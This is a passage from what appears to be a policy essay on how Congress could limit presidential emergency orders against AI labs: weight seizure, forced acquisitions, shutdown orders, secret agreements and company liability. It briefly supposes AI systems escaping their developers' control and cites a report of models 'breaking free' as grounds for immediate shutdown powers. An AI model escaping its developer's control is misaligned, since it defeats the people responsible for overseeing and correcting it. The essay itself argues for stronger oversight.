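| The three companies must sponsor a joint planning office for five years | Passes if they agree | Passes for 180 days, with public notice |
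| The Treasury will buy 10% of the chip designer and 10% of the lab | Passes if the money comes from another law | Stops at the second purchase |
| The cloud company may acquire the lab despite the separation law | May pass if the ban is only a regulation | Stops unless Congress votes for it |

The limits stop the most intrusive parts of the order. If the lab sues on the first day, the automatic suspension lets it keep its weights until the court rules. Without the suspension, officials might have a copy that evening. But the project still gets the chips and computing, because the limits mostly don't restrict the powers used to obtain them.

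The president could then rewrite the order. Officials would sign a contract with a rival willing to supply its model for surveillance, instead of compelling the lab, and place a rated order with the cloud company. The duty to buy from several suppliers would have helped keep that rival in business. None of the seven limits would stop this, and neither would the separation law, since no company buys another. Only a law banning the surveillance itself, whoever supplies the model, would stop it. Limits on emergency powers therefore need to be paired with rules on use, at least for the few uses that people fear most.

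### Whether emergencies allow time for these rules

A rule that delays a justified emergency order could lead to deaths. The best way to address this is to treat orders to stop something differently from orders to hand something over, because a company can restart a model after a mistaken shutdown but cannot undo the government's copying of its weights. If an AI system has escaped its developer's control, officials should be able to order a shutdown immediately, as the AI Kill Switch Act would allow.

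Shutdown orders also need a limit, because a president could use them to silence a lab. They might expire after seven days unless a judge renewed them. Lee's 30-day deadline for emergencies seems manageable too, since Congress authorized the use of force three days after the September 11 attacks. The rules would hinder the response to an attack if the government needed a particular lab's model within hours and the lab refused, though the government could probably use another lab's model.

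### Whether secrecy defeats public notice

Officials can classify an agreement, and companies may prefer to keep it secret. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the administration was developing secret safety measures with the companies, while lawmakers criticized its strategy as ad hoc. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since details of a model's weaknesses would help attackers.

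Congress could let officials withhold an agreement's technical details but require them to disclose its existence, members, legal basis and expiry date. A few designated members of Congress would see the technical details. If companies lost their antitrust defense when an agreement was kept secret, they would have their own reason to insist on publication. This would work less well if they expected Congress to grant them retroactive immunity, as it did for telephone companies in 2008. Congress can also punish officials for not reporting. For example, the Senate's defense bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet certain requirements, according to Field.

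### Which limits help against a president who ignores the law

A deadline for judicial review or a duty to publish will not stop a president who defies the courts. Limits still help if they influence the people needed to carry out the order, such as whoever connects the machines at the cloud company or sends the weights from the lab. These people are more likely to refuse if the order is plainly illegal and they could suffer for obeying it.

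Congress could remove the DPA's legal shield for companies that follow orders a statute expressly forbids, such as an order to strip a model of its safeguards. It could also give people harmed by such an order many years to sue the company. A president can pardon executives for federal crimes but cannot cancel their company's liability to the people it harmed. Fear of later liability led telegraph companies to ask repeatedly for protection in the 1940s.

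Expiry dates help for a similar reason. Once a power has lapsed, a president has to ask companies to obey an order that clearly has no legal basis, rather than one whose legality lawyers could dispute for months. Legal protection for employees also keeps some value if they can report to Congress and not only to an inspector general whom the president can fire. But a statute cannot protect employees from a government willing to arrest them, and it makes little difference at a company whose managers want the president to succeed.
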